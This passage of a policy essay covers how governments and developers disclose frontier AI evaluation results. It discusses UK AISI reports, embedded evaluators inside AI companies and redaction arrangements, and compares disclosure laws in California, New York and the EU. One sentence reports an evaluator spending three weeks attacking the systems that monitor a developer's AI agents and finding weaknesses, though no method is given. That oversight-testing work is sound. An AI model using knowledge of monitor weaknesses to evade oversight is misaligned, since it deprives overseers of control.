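UK AISI kept publishing during the same months. Its reports on Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 show that a government can tell the public roughly how capable a model is without releasing its test material.

The United States also gains less from secrecy when Britain publishes. If both governments test the same model and Britain publishes the score, foreign readers learn it even if the United States withholds it. American secrecy then protects only what Britain does not publish, mostly the tasks and the flaws.

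UK AISI is an imperfect alternative. British ministers could tell it to stop, much as American officials reportedly told CAISI. It depends on developers for early access to closed models, so it has a reason to avoid offending them. Its budget is also about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, which may explain some of the difference in output. But UK AISI has published reports regularly, so people would notice if they suddenly stopped, and that gives ministers some reason not to stop them.

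### Evaluators inside the developer's offices

Some of the most important facts concern how a developer uses its own models, so government tests never cover them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside the company with roughly the access of a senior employee. In March 2026 METR tried this at Anthropic, where one evaluator spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host such assessments.

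An evaluator who sees this much will also see trade secrets, so the two sides have to agree beforehand on what the public will learn. Charnock and colleagues set out four options:

| Public disclosure | What readers learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that the assessment happened | No outside pressure to fix anything |
| A statement that it took place | The developer, purpose and dates | Readers may mistake taking part for passing |
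| A summary report | Scope, main findings, access, limits and recommendations | Readers can't examine the evidence |
| A detailed report | The methods, evidence and open questions as well | More work, and more risk of exposing secrets |

They recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The evaluator would control the text. The developer could point out factual errors and ask for narrow redactions, for example to protect security or another company's confidential information. It could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. The evaluator would tell readers whether any redactions affected the conclusions.

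The early assessments did not meet this standard. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the agreed description of the assessment's scope and terms. In a broader report that drew on the work at Anthropic, METR said it had left out some context without marking every omission. In both cases, readers had to trust that the evaluator would have objected to a serious cut.

Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let the developer block the findings but still require a public statement of the assessment's purpose and dates. They see it as a way to persuade reluctant companies, at the cost of hiding bad results. It may not hide them very well. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 per cent of assessments find a serious problem, and developers block 80 per cent of those reports and 5 per cent of the rest. A statement without findings then means an 87 per cent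 chance of a serious problem:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.87

The developer would suffer most of the damage to its reputation, and other companies would learn nothing about how to avoid the problem. The developer would be better off with a right to redact particular details.

Someone also has to act on what the evaluators find. Charnock and colleagues would send serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and eventually to a government body if that failed. Until a law prevents it, however, a developer can end the arrangement when its contract allows.

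### Legal duties to publish

California, New York and the European Union have begun to take part of the decision away from developers.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. They may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. But they have to describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

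New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach closely, so large developers will have similar duties to publish. These developers will have to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. Companies that sign the safety chapter give the EU's AI Office a full report on each of their riskiest models. They publish only a summary, and only when publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

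| | Duty to publish | Permitted redactions | Who can check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (in force) | Framework, and a summary of risk results for each new frontier model | Trade secrets, security, public safety, legal duties | The state attorney general can sue, and the original survives for five years |
| New York (from January 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | A new state office, and the attorney general |
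| EU code (voluntary, under a binding act) | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Details that would weaken safeguards, commercial secrets | The AI Office has a fuller report |

The EU requires more disclosure to a regulator and less to the public. California gives the public a clearer right to a summary and an explanation of what is missing, but a reader who doubts a redaction can't see the original and must rely on the attorney general to pursue it. None of the three requires a developer to publish its transcripts or test questions, so they all allow the kind of report the institute wrote about its trial.

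Checks are stricter when outsiders take part. The EU code requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators. Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues count among the new legal requirements, requires large developers to hire a third party to audit their compliance each year. Unlike a reader, an auditor can compare the published summary with the original.

All these duties fall on developers, so none of them would have made CAISI publish a report or the White House release its framework. A similar law for government testers could require them to publish the main finding by default, on a fixed timetable, and let a security agency remove particular details. The agency would have to give written reasons to an independent board whose members have clearances and see every full result. The H5N1 advisory board could only make recommendations, so this board would need the power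 to restore a passage, subject to a written appeal to the head of government. The government could still overrule the board on a dangerous detail, but a named official would have to make that decision, and the board could publish how many times this had happened.
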